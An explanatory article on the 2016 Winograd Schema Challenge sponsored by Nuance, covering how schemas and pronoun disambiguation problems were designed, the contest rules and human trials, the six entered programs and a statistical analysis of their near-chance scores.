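# The 2016 Winograd Schema Challenge: the contest sponsored by Nuance and its results

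## What was the Winograd Schema Challenge meant to show?

The Winograd Schema Challenge tests whether a computer program can work out what a pronoun refers to when grammar alone doesn't settle it. Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed it in 2011 as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. The speech-software company Nuance Communications sponsored its only public contest, held in July 2016 at IJCAI, an international AI conference, in New York. Four teams entered six programs. The best program scored 58%. Random guessing would have scored about 44%, and the $25,000 prize required at least 90%, so nobody won it. Levesque and the researchers who ran the contest thought a program could do well only by having everyday knowledge of the world and reasoning with it.

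### How a schema works

The challenge is named after Terry Winograd, who wrote one of the best-known early programs for understanding English. Winograd's 1972 book includes the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", they take it to mean the demonstrators. In the 1970 thesis behind the book, the people asking for the permit were women, and Winograd observed that a French translator would have to decide who "they" were because the French pronoun has a gender. NYU's *A Collection of Winograd Schemas* includes both versions.

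Levesque's own standard example needs less knowledge of politics:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big. Which object is too big?
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small. Which object is too small?

The answer is the trophy in the first case and the suitcase in the second. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences like these, which differ in one word or short phrase that changes what a pronoun refers to. The word or phrase that changes is called the special word, and either sentence with its question is called a schema half. *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) defines the form more exactly. The sentence names two parties of the same sort (two men, two women, two objects or two groups). The pronoun can grammatically refer to either party, and they are the only permitted answers.

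A program taking the test sees one half of each schema, picked at random. Suppose it follows the rule that a pronoun refers to whatever the sentence names first. It will answer "the trophy" for both halves, which is right for "big" and wrong for "small". If it chooses the nearest preceding noun instead, it will answer "the suitcase" for both, which is right only for "small". Any rule that ignores the special word must give the same answer for both halves, because they are otherwise identical. Since the correct answers differ, the rule is right for exactly one half of each schema and succeeds half the time on average. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about rules based on recency. On a test of 50 questions, the length Levesque and colleagues had in mind, a rule that ignores the special word would average 25 correct answers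 and would reach 35 only about once in 300 attempts.

The precaution was necessary because rules of this sort work on ordinary prose. Morgenstern, Davis and Ortiz explain in *Planning, Executing, and Evaluating the Winograd Schema Challenge* that a pronoun at the start of a clause or sentence refers more often to the subject of the previous one than to its object. In their example, a customer walks into a bank and stabs a teller, and the next sentence is "He was immediately taken to the emergency room." Under the subject rule, "he" is the customer, which is wrong here but would be right if the sentence ended with "police station".

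### What the special word must not give away

Even with one word swapped, a program could still take another kind of shortcut by ignoring the rest of the sentence and matching the special word to one of the two nouns. Levesque and colleagues ruled out two forms of this shortcut.

One kind of flawed schema relies on selectional restrictions, which are limits on which words can sensibly go together. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" and its partner sentence, which ends in "carcinogenic", look like a schema. But because pills cannot be pregnant and women cannot be carcinogenic, a program could answer both halves while ignoring the words "stopped taking". Morgenstern and colleagues accept that knowing this about pills is a kind of common sense, but they call it shallow compared with the bank example, where a reader has to combine several facts about stabbings, injuries,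 crime and arrest.

The other form relies on frequency. In "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", either vehicle could be going fast, but "racecar" and "fast" appear together so often in English text that a program could pick the right answer by counting. Levesque and colleagues therefore replaced the racecar with a delivery truck. In other schemas they used randomly chosen personal names, because "Joan" is no more associated with giving help than "Susan" is. They called a schema "Google-proof" if this kind of counting would not solve it.

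Questions also had to be so easy for people that a reader would ideally not notice the ambiguity. This ruled out some promising pairs. "Frank was jealous when Bill said that he was the winner of the competition" is clear enough, but if "pleased" replaces "jealous", "he" could be either man, since Frank might be happy for Bill. In the repaired version, Bill is Frank's longtime rival, and Frank feels either "vindicated" or "crushed".

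Anyone can check that the swap defeats rules of word order by reading the two sentences, but whether a schema is Google-proof has to be estimated. Ernest Davis of New York University, who wrote most of the early schemas, tested some doubtful ones with Google's page counts. One concerned an uncle who still wins at tennis although he is 30 years "older" (or, in the other half, although his nephew is 30 years "younger"). "Uncle older" returned 14.5 million pages and "uncle younger" 9.6 million, but "older" alone was nearly four times as common as "younger", so "uncle" seemed to have no special tie to "older". The notes to the NYU collection include a warning that such counts are notoriously unreliable. Kocijan and colleagues, including Davis and Leora Morgenstern, later conceded that the condition had never been precise, because nobody had specified which body of text to count in and Google's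 results vary between users and over time.

### The case against the Turing test

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed setting aside the question of whether machines can really think and asking instead whether they can produce behaviour that would require thought in a person. Levesque and colleagues accepted this proposal and considered typed English a good enough medium, but they objected to using conversation as the test.

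A machine taking the Turing test has to deceive. If asked "How tall are you?", it must either dodge the question or invent a height. Levesque and colleagues thought a machine should be able to show that it is thinking without pretending to be someone it isn't. Conversation also makes deception easy, because people overlook so much in it. ELIZA, a program from 1966, convinced some users that they were talking to a psychiatrist, mostly by encouraging them to go on. In the Loebner competition, a restricted version of the Turing test, the transcripts were full of puns, jokes, quotations and emotional outbursts, with few direct answers. Judges had five minutes to decide, but more time might not have helped, since two judges may disagree even after reading the same long transcript.

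The complaint gained some publicity in 2014, when a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old boy, persuaded ten of thirty judges in five-minute conversations that it was human. Morgenstern and colleagues attributed its success to its skill at shallow conversation.

Levesque and colleagues considered two existing tests before settling on pronouns. Captchas, the distorted digits that websites use to keep out automated visitors, separated people from the machines of the time very well. But a classifier trained on a huge database of distorted digits might one day match people at the task, and nobody would conclude that it could think, because the task was too narrow. Several sceptics soon said much the same of pronouns. Levesque and colleagues had more sympathy for a challenge called recognizing textual entailment, in which a program decides whether one sentence follows from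 another. It left no room for evasion, but "follows from" proved hard to define. Most people told that police had recovered Edvard Munch's "The Scream" would agree that the painting was worth more than $1,000, although nothing in the sentence strictly implies it.

A pronoun question with two possible answers keeps the format and avoids the slippery notion. It needs no expert judge, and a computer can mark the answers. "It's multiple choice, so you can't trick your way out of it," Charles Ortiz, who helped to organise the 2016 contest, told IEEE Spectrum.

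### From right answers to knowledge

Levesque and colleagues wrote that the strongest claim about a program that passed might be that it is thinking in the full sense usually reserved for people. They declined to defend this, since it would draw them into the philosophical dispute that Turing had tried to avoid. They instead defended a claim already made in Levesque's 2011 paper, that a program that answers correctly is very probably "engaging in behaviour that we would say shows thinking in people" (quoted in Wolff 2018, *Interpreting Winograd Schemas Via the SP Theory of Intelligence*).

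That is a claim about behaviour. The test appealed to its designers because of their view of what must lie behind that behaviour, which they argued for by elimination. The councilmen sentence does not state that councils worry about disorder or that demonstrators sometimes cause it, and the statistical properties of "feared" and "advocated" could not plausibly switch the answer from one group to the other. So the reader must be drawing on background knowledge, and Levesque and colleagues held that using such knowledge is what people informally call thinking. They expected that a successful program would also need commonsense knowledge about space, time, physical objects, emotions and social life.

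Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz illustrate this in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* with a sentence that has two possible endings. John takes a water bottle out of a backpack either "so that it would be lighter" or "so that it would be handy". In the first version, "it" is the backpack, and a reader can work this out by knowing that removing an object makes the container lighter but doesn't change the object's own weight. Recognizing that "it" is the bottle in the second version requires knowing that things are easier to reach outside a bulky bag than in it.

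Levesque made the argument more broadly in his lecture for IJCAI's 2013 research excellence award, published as *On our best behaviour* (Levesque, 2014). One of its examples, as Wolff recounts it, is the question "Could a crocodile run a steeplechase?" A person can answer by thinking about short legs and high hurdles. A shortcut is to answer no because one has never heard of a crocodile doing so. Both methods give the right answer, but Levesque still thought behaviour was a good enough guide to intelligence. He proposed choosing questions on which such shortcuts fail, and directing research at "what needs to be *known*, how to represent it symbolically" and how to use it. He acknowledged large obstacles. People learn much of what they know through language but need knowledge to understand it, and even what a child knows looks complex and computationally demanding to use.

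This is the outlook of knowledge representation, the branch of AI in which Levesque made his career. Its programme, which goes back to John McCarthy in the 1950s, is to write knowledge down explicitly in a formal language and supply procedures that reason with it. Levesque and colleagues called this the most likely path to success on their test, though they did not require it. If statistical methods applied to large collections of text worked better, they wrote, "so be it". But a few paragraphs later they added that a system using statistics alone, with no world knowledge and nothing like reasoning, would not conform to the spirit of the test. The two remarks are in tension, because the rules allowed any method but a high score by such a system would have counted against the test.

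The schemas' design also ruled out other ways of answering less completely than it seemed to. It excluded any rule that ignores the special word, but excluding other methods depended on the designers' judgment of what statistics over text could achieve. People answer by using knowledge, but that does not prove there is no other way. The challenge further assumed that correctly resolving some dozens of pronouns would indicate common sense in general. Kocijan and colleagues recall a belief that a system able to reason with the knowledge in the schemas would know much more besides and be able to learn more still.

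### Early doubts

Some of the first people to hear of the idea attacked it at exactly these points. Kocijan and colleagues report their objections.

Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, wrote to Davis on 5 February 2011 that he liked Winograd's sentence but regarded it as "just one type of example among thousands of types". He predicted that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" for pronouns and no progress on understanding. He thought a prize would attract clever engineers looking for tricks, but would not move anyone to take up the far more daunting question of what understanding language is.

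Two months later Ed Hovy, a researcher in language processing, told Morgenstern that this was probably the sort of problem a smart graduate student could solve, given the right resources. After Morgenstern presented the 2012 paper at a conference on knowledge representation, Craig Boutilier observed that challenges tend to get solved sooner or later. He asked whether the proponents would be convinced that a program was intelligent just because it had passed. In 2013 several researchers, including Ortiz himself, suggested that programs should have to explain their answers, to guard against success without common sense.

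Hofstadter's email survives in his own words, but the remarks of Hovy and Boutilier are recollections set down a decade later by people who knew how the challenge had turned out. The remarks are still informative because none of these critics disputed that the questions were hard for the programs of the day, but they doubted that answering them would be evidence of much else.

### From proposal to contest

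Despite the doubts, the idea gained support among researchers on commonsense reasoning, who needed a way to measure progress. Ortiz told IEEE Spectrum that neighbouring fields such as computer vision and machine learning had shared challenge problems for this purpose, "whereas we really didn't have one". Participants discussed the gap at the community's biennial symposium, held in Cyprus in May 2013, and agreed to make the Winograd Schema Challenge a high priority.

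Ortiz, a research manager at Nuance, also persuaded the company to put up a prize fund. Nuance sold voice and language software and was working on conversational assistants. Products such as Siri and Cortana mostly handled one request at a time. Nuance wanted the next generation to sustain a dialogue, which is full of pronouns and unstated assumptions.

Nuance announced its sponsorship on 28 July 2014 at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in Quebec City. Eugene Goostman, a program modelling a 13-year-old boy, had been in the news that summer, and the company's statement mentioned the program's sceptical reception. Ortiz said in the announcement that the challenge would help to measure research progress and lead to "smarter personal assistants". Nuance also described the test as a way to judge whether a program "has truly modeled human level intelligence",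 a much stronger claim than Levesque had been willing to defend. Ortiz was more careful when IEEE Spectrum asked him two years later what a win would prove. He said the program would have demonstrated a significant amount of commonsense knowledge, but many other problems in AI would remain. Under the 2014 plan, the research group CommonsenseReasoning.org would run the contest every year, with the first entries due on 1 October 2015.

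## How was the 2016 contest set up?

Nuance planned to hold the first contest in late 2015, but it took place on 12 July 2016. By then the organisers, Ernest Davis, Leora Morgenstern and Charles Ortiz, had changed the prizes and added an opening round of questions that were not Winograd schemas. Levesque and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus advised them. The conference website, IJCAI's *25th International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), lists the event for a Tuesday morning, from 8:30 to 12:30.

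### Two rounds

The final rules, *Updated Winograd Schema Challenge Contest Rules* (2016), describe two rounds of at least 60 questions each. The first round used only pronoun disambiguation problems (PDPs), which are short passages, usually adapted from published works, in which a program has to work out what one marked pronoun refers to. Unlike a Winograd schema, a PDP needs no partner sentence and can offer more than two answers. The second round would use schema halves and be open only to programs that scored at least 90% in the first. If none did, the organisers would not hold it.

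One PDP in the contest came from a picture book by William Steig: "The donkey wished a wart on its hind leg would disappear, and it did." The options for the last "it" were the donkey, the wart and the leg. The answer is the wart, because "and it did" means that the wish came true. Choosing the subject of the sentence would wrongly give the donkey, and choosing the closest noun before "it" would wrongly give the leg. But "did" stands for "disappeared", and the subject of "disappear" earlier in the sentence is the wart. A program could find the answer by looking up that subject, without using any knowledge about wishes or warts.

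Some passages supplied several questions. Commonsense Reasoning's *Pronoun Disambiguation Problems*, a page of samples for entrants, includes a passage about Babar, the elephant in Jean de Brunhoff's children's books. Babar wonders how to get new clothing, and a rich old man understands that "he is longing for a fine suit". The passage ends, "As he likes to make people happy, he gives him his wallet." Five of the passage's pronouns are test questions, and each could refer to Babar or the old man.

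Babar longs for a suit because he wants clothes. IEEE Spectrum pointed out that a program might work this out by statistics alone, because "suit" and "clothing" are related words. To see that the old man is the one who likes to make people happy, a reader needs to know that gifts please people and that a rich man can afford them. The other three answers then follow. The old man gives, "him" is Babar, and the wallet belongs to the old man because he is giving it away. A program that mistook Babar for the giver could easily get four of the five answers wrong. To limit this effect, the organisers asked no more than three questions about any passage in the contest itself.

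Each team had to send a representative with a laptop to run its program. A missing answer counted as wrong, so guessing could not lower a score. Morgenstern and colleagues planned to block wireless connections in the room and offer a monitored cable link to a few sites, including Google's search engine. If a program in line for a prize had used the link, they would keep the laptop and repeat the test within two weeks. Potential winners also had three weeks to submit a paper explaining their algorithms and sources of knowledge, and would be disqualified if they didn't.

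The rules did not require programs to explain their answers, although Ortiz and others had suggested this in 2013. Davis (2015), in *What can go wrong with the Winograd Schema Challenge*, had argued against requiring explanations, partly because judges' opinions would replace a simple score. People would also find it hard to explain their answers. Asked why a sack of potatoes placed above a bag of flour had to be moved first, many would just say that it was on top. Davis thought a program could probably fake an explanation like that more easily than it could find the right answer.

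### Why passages from books came first

Schemas are slow to write. Davis wrote most of the published ones in the summer of 2010, working an hour a day for a month. Kocijan and colleagues report that he could reliably write three an hour and almost never more. In the autumn of 2015 he wrote another 60 for the coming contest, at a somewhat slower pace. Promising ideas often failed. One schema began "Tom's books are full of mistakes" and then called some of "them" either "foolish", meaning the mistakes, or "worthless", meaning the books. But "foolish mistake" is a much more common association than "foolish book", and Davis and his colleagues found no way to fix the schema.

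This mattered more once Nuance offered to sponsor a regular contest. Levesque's challenge was originally a one-time event, but the organisers now expected to need new questions every year or two and planned to publish each set after use. With PDPs in the first round, they would use up schemas only on programs with a good chance of solving them. Morgenstern and colleagues called this reason "entirely pragmatic" but found two further advantages. Ambiguous pronouns are common in real text, whereas schemas are artificial, so a program that resolved such pronouns would be doing something useful. Passages by many writers might also draw on commonsense knowledge that a few people inventing schemas would not think of. In one contest passage, Mama sits down beside Alice: "Gently she stroked her hair and let the child weep." Kocijan and colleagues observe that this involves ideas about parenting and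 comfort that the existing schemas lack.

Using pronoun disambiguation problems (PDPs) meant losing the protection that a paired sentence gives against rules that ignore the special word. Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee a program solves PDPs with common sense rather than sentence structure.

Davis and Pan (2015), in *A Corpus of Challenging Pronoun Disambiguation Problems, Adapted from Children’s Books*, had earlier assembled 403 PDPs as a possible qualifying round. They noticed that a pronoun used as a subject usually refers to the most recent suitable subject, and one used as an object to the most recent suitable object. This rule was so reliable that they removed most of the passages to which it applied. It applied to 61 of the remaining cases and was right in 45 of them (74%). The contest used different passages, so this rate can't be assumed to hold there,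 but the same kind of structural shortcut was available.

In his 2015 note, Davis called the paired format "a crutch to the challenge developer", since a program sees only one sentence of each pair and the pairing merely helps the question writer exclude easy methods. To keep some of the protection that pairs give, he suggested mixing schema halves and natural passages in roughly equal numbers. A program with a trick that worked on only one kind would get all of those right and about half of the others, for a total of 75%, so a pass mark of around 85% would exclude it. The 2016 rules kept both kinds of question but put them in separate rounds. A program had to do well on both to win the grand prize, but none reached the second round, so all the contest's scores come from questions without the paired-sentence check.

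### Testing the questions on people

The organisers tested their material on people shortly before the contest. In *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016*, Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz (2016) describe a pool of 108 PDPs, drawn from 66 passages, and 89 new schemas. They recruited 21 participants through New York University's computer science department, 14 of them non-native speakers of English. Participants answered on paper and could write "X" if they thought a question was truly ambiguous.

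Because seeing one half of a schema might influence how someone reads the other, the researchers divided the halves at random between two test papers and gave no one both papers. Nineteen people took the PDPs, and nine took each schema paper. Overall, 91% of their answers matched the designers' intended answers. The averages were 91% on the PDPs and 92% and 93% on the two schema papers. Individual scores on the PDPs ranged from 76% to 100%. Native speakers averaged 95% and the others 88%, but the gap almost disappears when the three lowest scorers are excluded.

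The trial also exposed some bad questions. On three of the 178 schema halves, fewer than half of the participants chose the intended answer. On every PDP, at least 12 of the 19 participants chose the intended answer.

The organisers chose 60 of the 108 PDPs for the contest. All 19 participants had agreed with the designers on 33 of these problems, 18 participants on another 19 problems, 17 on six and 16 on two. In total, 1,103 of the 1,140 answers, or 96.75%, were the intended ones. Davis and colleagues cautioned that this figure is not statistically sound, because it comes from the same answers they had used to select the questions. A new group of readers would probably score somewhat lower.

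Morgenstern and colleagues had earlier set a standard that sounds stricter, under which all human testers would correctly answer the same 90% or more of the questions. Only 55% of the final questions had unanimous answers. But their plan required just three testers, and 19 people are much less likely to be unanimous. Three of the 19 picked at random would all have given the intended answer to about 54 of the 60 questions on average, or just over 90%.

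Davis and colleagues concluded only that 90% was a conservative bar for near-human performance. They did not claim to have measured how well people in general understand pronouns. Their group was small and unrepresentative, with many non-native speakers but also, presumably, many people who were good at tests. They had selected the problems to emphasise certain abilities. The task also differed from ordinary reading, which usually provides more context and may not require the reader to identify every pronoun. A larger study by David Bender in 2015, in which 403 online workers answered 40 questions each, had found an accuracy of 92.1%.

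The same pool of 108 PDPs is the source of the usual chance score. It had 74 problems with two options, 27 with three, four with four and three with five. A program that guessed at random would expect to get this many right:

74/2 + 27/3 + 4/4 + 3/5 = 37 + 9 + 1 + 0.6 = 47.6

That is 44% of 108. The expected score from random guessing is slightly higher for the 60 questions actually used, by less than one question. In the copy published as Hugging Face's *Winograd Schema Challenge*, 45 have two options, 12 have three, one has four and two have five, which gives 27.15 expected correct answers, or 45%. On schema halves, random guessing would have scored 50%.

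### Changing dates and prizes

The organisers moved the contest from October 2015 to February 2016, planning to hold it at the AAAI conference in Phoenix. Morgenstern and colleagues wrote that they would delay it again if nobody entered. The organisers later moved it to IJCAI in July.

The prize terms also changed. *Updated Winograd Schema Challenge Competition Rules*, which is undated, appears to be a draft of the final rules, because it still lists the minimum score for the smaller prizes as "TBD".

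| Source | Condition for the $25,000 prize | Smaller prizes |
|---|---|---|
| Nuance, 2014 | Reach the baseline for human performance | $3,000 and $2,000 for the top two entries if none reached it |
| Morgenstern and colleagues, 2016 | At least 90%, or within three points of human agreement, whichever is higher | Amounts not stated |
| *Updated Winograd Schema Challenge Competition Rules* | At least 90%, or within three points of human performance, whichever is higher | $3,000 and $1,500, above a minimum not yet set |
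| *Updated Winograd Schema Challenge Contest Rules* | 90% in both rounds | $1,000, $750 and $500 for the top three programs above 65% |
| Davis and colleagues, after the contest | At least 90% in both rounds and within 5% of human performance | Not mentioned |

If human performance means the 96.75% from the trial, a program needed 54 correct answers out of 60 under the flat 90% rule, 56 under the 5% version and 57 under the three-point version. No program scored high enough for the difference to matter. The change to the smaller prizes did affect the outcome, because under the 2014 terms the two best entries would have shared $5,000 whatever they scored. In 2016 a program needed at least 40 correct answers to win anything, and none did.

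### A complaint about late notice

Patrick Dhondt, an independent entrant from the Netherlands, had prepared for a different test. He explains in *How to teach a computer common sense* (2019), a post on his blog Artificial Detective, that he had worked from the 140 published example schemas. In another post, he writes that the organisers announced changes to the rules and the technical format three weeks before the deadline for posting entries. The draft rules set that deadline at 1 July, so the announcement would have come about a month before the contest. His program now had to handle long passages from old children's novels, often with several linked pronouns. He thought a score of 65% had been feasible before the change but was unlikely after it.

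The organisers had made the idea public. Davis and Pan's description of a qualifying round is dated June 2015, and Morgenstern and colleagues explained their reasons in an issue of *AI Magazine* that came out on 13 April 2016, according to its publisher, AAAI (2016). Dhondt found those reasons "sensible enough" but objected that they had appeared in a members' magazine, while the contest website, where entrants would look for the rules, did not reflect the decision until too late.

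He also reports that some would-be participants backed out, but he doesn't name them, and his is the only account of the withdrawals. He explains the absence of companies such as Google and IBM differently, saying that a winner had to publish its methods and that the press would treat any score below human level as a failure.

Dhondt proposed putting the schemas first in the next contest. Programs would then face the kind of question that entrants had practised on, but the organisers would have to use up their scarce unpublished schemas to test every program.

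## Which programs entered, and how well did they do?

Quan Liu of the University of Science and Technology of China entered three programs. Nicos Isaak of the Open University of Cyprus, Patrick Dhondt and the French independent researcher Denis Robert entered one each. All six programs answered the same 60 pronoun disambiguation problems. In their report on the contest, Davis and colleagues gave Liu's programs two sets of scores:

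| Program | Correct out of 60 | Correct on repaired input files |
|---|---|---|
| Liu (1) | 28 (46.7%) | 29 (48.3%) |
| Liu (2) | 29 (48.3%) | 35 (58.3%) |
| Liu (3) | 27 (45.0%) | 35 (58.3%) |
| Isaak | 29 (48.3%) | – |
| Dhondt | 27 (45.0%) | – |
| Robert | 19 (31.7%) | – |

The programs received their questions as XML, a structured text format, and unexpected punctuation in the files caused errors in Liu's three entries. Davis and colleagues wrote that the problem affected "a handful of questions", but it must have affected at least eight, since Liu's third program gained eight correct answers when the problem was fixed.

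This is why press reports of the contest disagree. MIT Technology Review's *Tougher Turing Test Exposes Chatbots’ Stupidity* (2016), published the same week, gave the best score as 48%, shared by Liu and Isaak. Liu's team told the magazine that its program reached almost 60% after a repair, and Leora Morgenstern replied that even this would be far below human accuracy. A few weeks later, Charles Ortiz told IEEE Spectrum that the top score was 58%. That score came from a second run. The magazine blamed the way Liu's system read the questions, but Davis and colleagues wrote of correcting the input files, so it isn't clear who was at fault.

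Dhondt counted 29 correct answers for his program, two more than the official 27. He mentioned some confusion over two answers the program had left out. Under the rules, missing answers counted as wrong.

The organisers' web page dates the contest to 11 July, but *Updated Winograd Schema Challenge Contest Rules* gives 12 July. The later date is more likely, since the conference programme lists the contest on Tuesday, which was 12 July.

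### Liu: causes and effects from text

Liu's team tried to collect commonsense knowledge automatically. They listed 7,500 common verbs, verb phrases and adjectives, then searched newspapers, novels and other texts for sentences that linked two of them as cause and effect (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2016, *Probabilistic Reasoning via Deep Learning*). From "Tom was arrested because Tom robbed the man", their software would identify the robber as the person arrested and add one to its count for "rob" leading to "be arrested". Each word could be active or passive, and affirmed or negated, so any two words had 16 possible links. "Rob" leading to "be arrested" was therefore counted separately from "be robbed" leading to "arrest". The search produced about a quarter of a million pairs, roughly half of them from novels.

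The team then trained a neural network on these pairs to estimate how likely one event is, given another. Their example is a schema half: "Paul tried to call George on the phone, but he wasn't successful." A person first reduces the sentence to three phrases. Paul's is "call", George's is "be called", and the pronoun's is "not successful". The network then makes two estimates:

- "not successful", given "call": 0.73
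- "not successful", given "be called": 0.54

The first number is higher, so the answer is Paul. If "available" replaces "successful", the estimates become 0.69 for the caller and 0.83 for the person called, and the answer switches to George. (The two numbers don't add up to 1 because each answers a separate question.)

In this example, the method changes its answer when the special word changes, as the paired format requires. But people had written the phrases for it and chosen suitable questions. From 278 published schema halves, the team picked 78 that depended on cause and effect, then dropped eight because the network lacked the necessary words. The better of two versions answered 43 of the remaining 70 correctly (61%), compared with an average of 35 for guessing.

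The contest entry used the cause-and-effect pairs less directly. The team describes it in Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2016), *Commonsense Knowledge Enhanced Embeddings for Solving Pronoun Disambiguation Problems*, a paper that came out in November, after the contest. The program represented each word by a vector, a list of numbers, which it learned by predicting the neighbours of words in Wikipedia. Words that occur in similar surroundings end up with similar vectors. The team added a penalty to make the vectors reflect the collected knowledge as well. Training maximised

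Q′ = Q − βD, where D = Σ max(0, s_unrelated − s_related)

Q measures how well the vectors predict neighbouring words, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Each term in D compares two similarities. Since winning causes happiness, for instance, "win" should be more similar to "happy" than to a randomly chosen word. The term is zero if it is; otherwise the penalty grows by the size of the shortfall, and training adjusts the vectors to correct the order of the similarities.

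To answer a question, the program combined the vectors of the words surrounding the pronoun and did the same for each candidate answer. In the version the paper describes in detail, the nearest word has a weight of 1, the next 0.7, the next 0.49 and so on. A second neural network then estimated how likely the pronoun and each candidate were to refer to the same thing. This network was trained on about 307,000 examples from OntoNotes, a collection of texts in which people had marked such references. The program chose the candidate that matched best.

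The contest version used a smaller Wikipedia text and only a small set of cause-and-effect pairs. The paper describes only one entry, which scored 58.3%. Ortiz said that all three entries were variations on deep learning, but how the other two differed from this one is not documented further.

### Isaak: rules from Wikipedia

Isaak's program also took knowledge from text, but turned it into logical rules. Ortiz described the entry as a hybrid that extracted knowledge from the web with a probabilistic engine. This description fits Wikisense, a system that Isaak and Michael (2016) present in *Tackling the Winograd Schema Challenge Through Machine Logical Inferences*, although they don't report its contest result.

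One example is "The cat caught the mouse because it was clever." Wikisense reduces the main clause to a relation in which a cat catches a mouse. It then searches a stored copy of Wikipedia for sentences containing both "catch" and "clever", collects up to a thousand, and identifies the subject and object of each verb. From these it learns weighted rules, one of which amounts to "if x catches something, x is clever". Applied to the original sentence, this rule implies that the cat is clever, so "it" refers to the cat.

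Wikisense accepts an answer only if the other candidate has at most 70% as much support. Otherwise it tries synonyms, then antonyms, then pairs such as "cat" and "clever", and finally counts which word tends to come before the other. These last steps are close to the word-counting that Levesque had hoped to exclude. The evidence could also be very thin. In Isaak and Michael's figures for their cat example, the direct search found no support for either animal, and a single point of support from synonyms decided the answer.

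On 286 published schema halves, Wikisense got 170 right and 89 wrong and left 27 unanswered. It was right on 66% of the questions it attempted, and would have scored about 64% overall if it had guessed the rest. Isaak's contest score was only 48%. One likely reason for the gap, the paper suggests, is that Wikisense looks for two candidates joined by a verb, such as cat and mouse, whereas the contest passages often spread the candidates over several sentences and could include more than two.

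The method also had trouble with pairs whose wording was nearly the same. In one pair, the firemen arrive either "before" or "after" the police "because they were coming from so far away". Wikisense chose the firemen as the meaning of "they" both times, so it got only one of the two right.

Several American university groups that had reported scores above 70% did not enter. The earlier results that Isaak and Michael review are less impressive than they look. Two systems scored 73% and 76%, but on a different collection of sentence pairs. Two others scored 73% and 70% on Levesque-style schemas, but attempted only 34% and 38% of the questions.

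### Dhondt and Robert: rules written by hand

Dhondt wrote his program's commonsense knowledge himself, as a set of general axioms. One, which he called "what goes around comes around", was that people return good or bad treatment. Another concerned where body parts can be. When no axiom applied, the program used rules of grammar and continuity, and if these failed, it chose the candidate closest to the pronoun.

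Robert's program is the least documented. Dhondt described its method only as logical inferences. He reported that the program scored low partly because Robert had built it for questions with two possible answers and learned too late that some would have more. Robert also told him that the algorithm didn't apply to most of the questions.

### Were the scores near chance?

Before anyone had confirmed the 58% score, Gary Marcus, who advised the organisers, told MIT Technology Review that the machines were "barely better than chance".

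A random guesser would average 27.15 correct answers on Hugging Face's copy of the 60 questions. How far a guesser's score would typically stray from this depends on the number of options. A question that a guesser gets right with probability p adds p(1 − p) to the variance, so the questions with two, three, four and five options together give

45 × 1/4 + 12 × 2/9 + 1 × 3/16 + 2 × 4/25 ≈ 14.4

The standard deviation is the square root of this, about 3.8 questions, so a guesser would score 29 or more about 36% of the time. The scores of Liu's first program, Isaak and Dhondt are therefore no evidence of ability.

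A score of 35 is harder to explain by luck, since one guesser would reach it about 2.7% of the time. (With the organisers' chance score of 44%, a guesser would reach 29 about 29% of the time and 35 about 1.7% of the time.) But 35 was the best result among six programs, and at least one of six independent guessers would score that high about 15% of the time. Liu's three programs were variations on the same approach, and counting them as one attempt lowers the figure to about 10%. Their similarity also means that a second program's score of 35 adds little evidence against luck.

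These calculations assume that a program guesses each answer independently. Real programs apply rules, and the 60 questions came from only 40 passages, so one misreading could make several answers wrong. Dhondt gives the example of a passage in which Larry used to help Dad at work, but now "he could not help him". His program took "he" to be Dad, returning the favour, and "him" to be Larry, so it got both pronouns wrong. If a program's answers about each passage were right or wrong together as far as possible, the standard deviation would rise to about 5, and a program with no real ability would score 35 or more about 7% of the time. Links between answers can also reduce the variation in scores, since a program that chose Larry for both pronouns would always get exactly one right.

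Random guessing would produce a score of 19 or less only about 2% of the time, so Robert's 19 is about as unusual as Liu's 35. But if his program failed on all 15 questions with more than two options and guessed the other 45, it would average 22.5 and score 19 or less nearly one time in five. Dhondt's explanation could therefore account for the result.

The test was also too short to rank the teams reliably. Isaak's program answered six fewer questions correctly than Liu's best, and chance could easily produce a gap that large between two equally good programs.

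A program that could solve just 14 of the 60 questions and guessed the rest would average 35 correct answers, the score of Liu's best two programs. To average the 54 required for the second round, it would have to solve 49. Liu's best two were 19 answers short of that round and five short of the 40 needed for the smallest prize. "Near chance" is accurate for most of the entries. It is a little harsh for Liu's best two, though the evidence that they did better than guessing is weak.

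### Where the right answers came from

Random guessing is also a low standard for these questions, because simple rules could beat it. Choosing whichever candidate the passage mentions first gives 32 correct answers on the published set, which is better than four of the six programs did and three fewer than the best. It is easy to pick a good rule after seeing the answers, but this one is plausible, and Levesque's paired sentences were meant to defeat this kind of rule.

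Dhondt found something similar in his own program. By his count it gave 29 correct answers, and 21 of them came from rules of continuity and grammar where no particular commonsense axiom applied. A typical continuity rule is that a pronoun with an active role refers to the last noun with an active role. In the passage about Larry and Dad, Larry helped before, so he is the one who can't help now. Dhondt thought it natural that such rules work on novels, since storytellers don't want readers to stop and puzzle over a pronoun.

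Dhondt then switched off every axiom except continuity and ran the test again, and the program got the same number right. He still believed that the other axioms had helped, because without them the correct answers were scattered more randomly and the program had often reached them for the wrong reasons. He may be right about individual answers.

Many of the mistakes had little to do with common sense either. A rule that treated "backward" as "back" also shortened "Edward" to "Ed", which the program could not find among the options. The program correctly worked out that "they" were the Freemans, but the plural "s" kept it from selecting them. In "takes Larry under his wing", it failed to rule out Larry as the owner of the wing. Its axiom about body parts would have excluded him, but the program had no record of people having wings. Falling back on the nearest candidate didn't help, since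 that was correct for only about a third of the pronouns.

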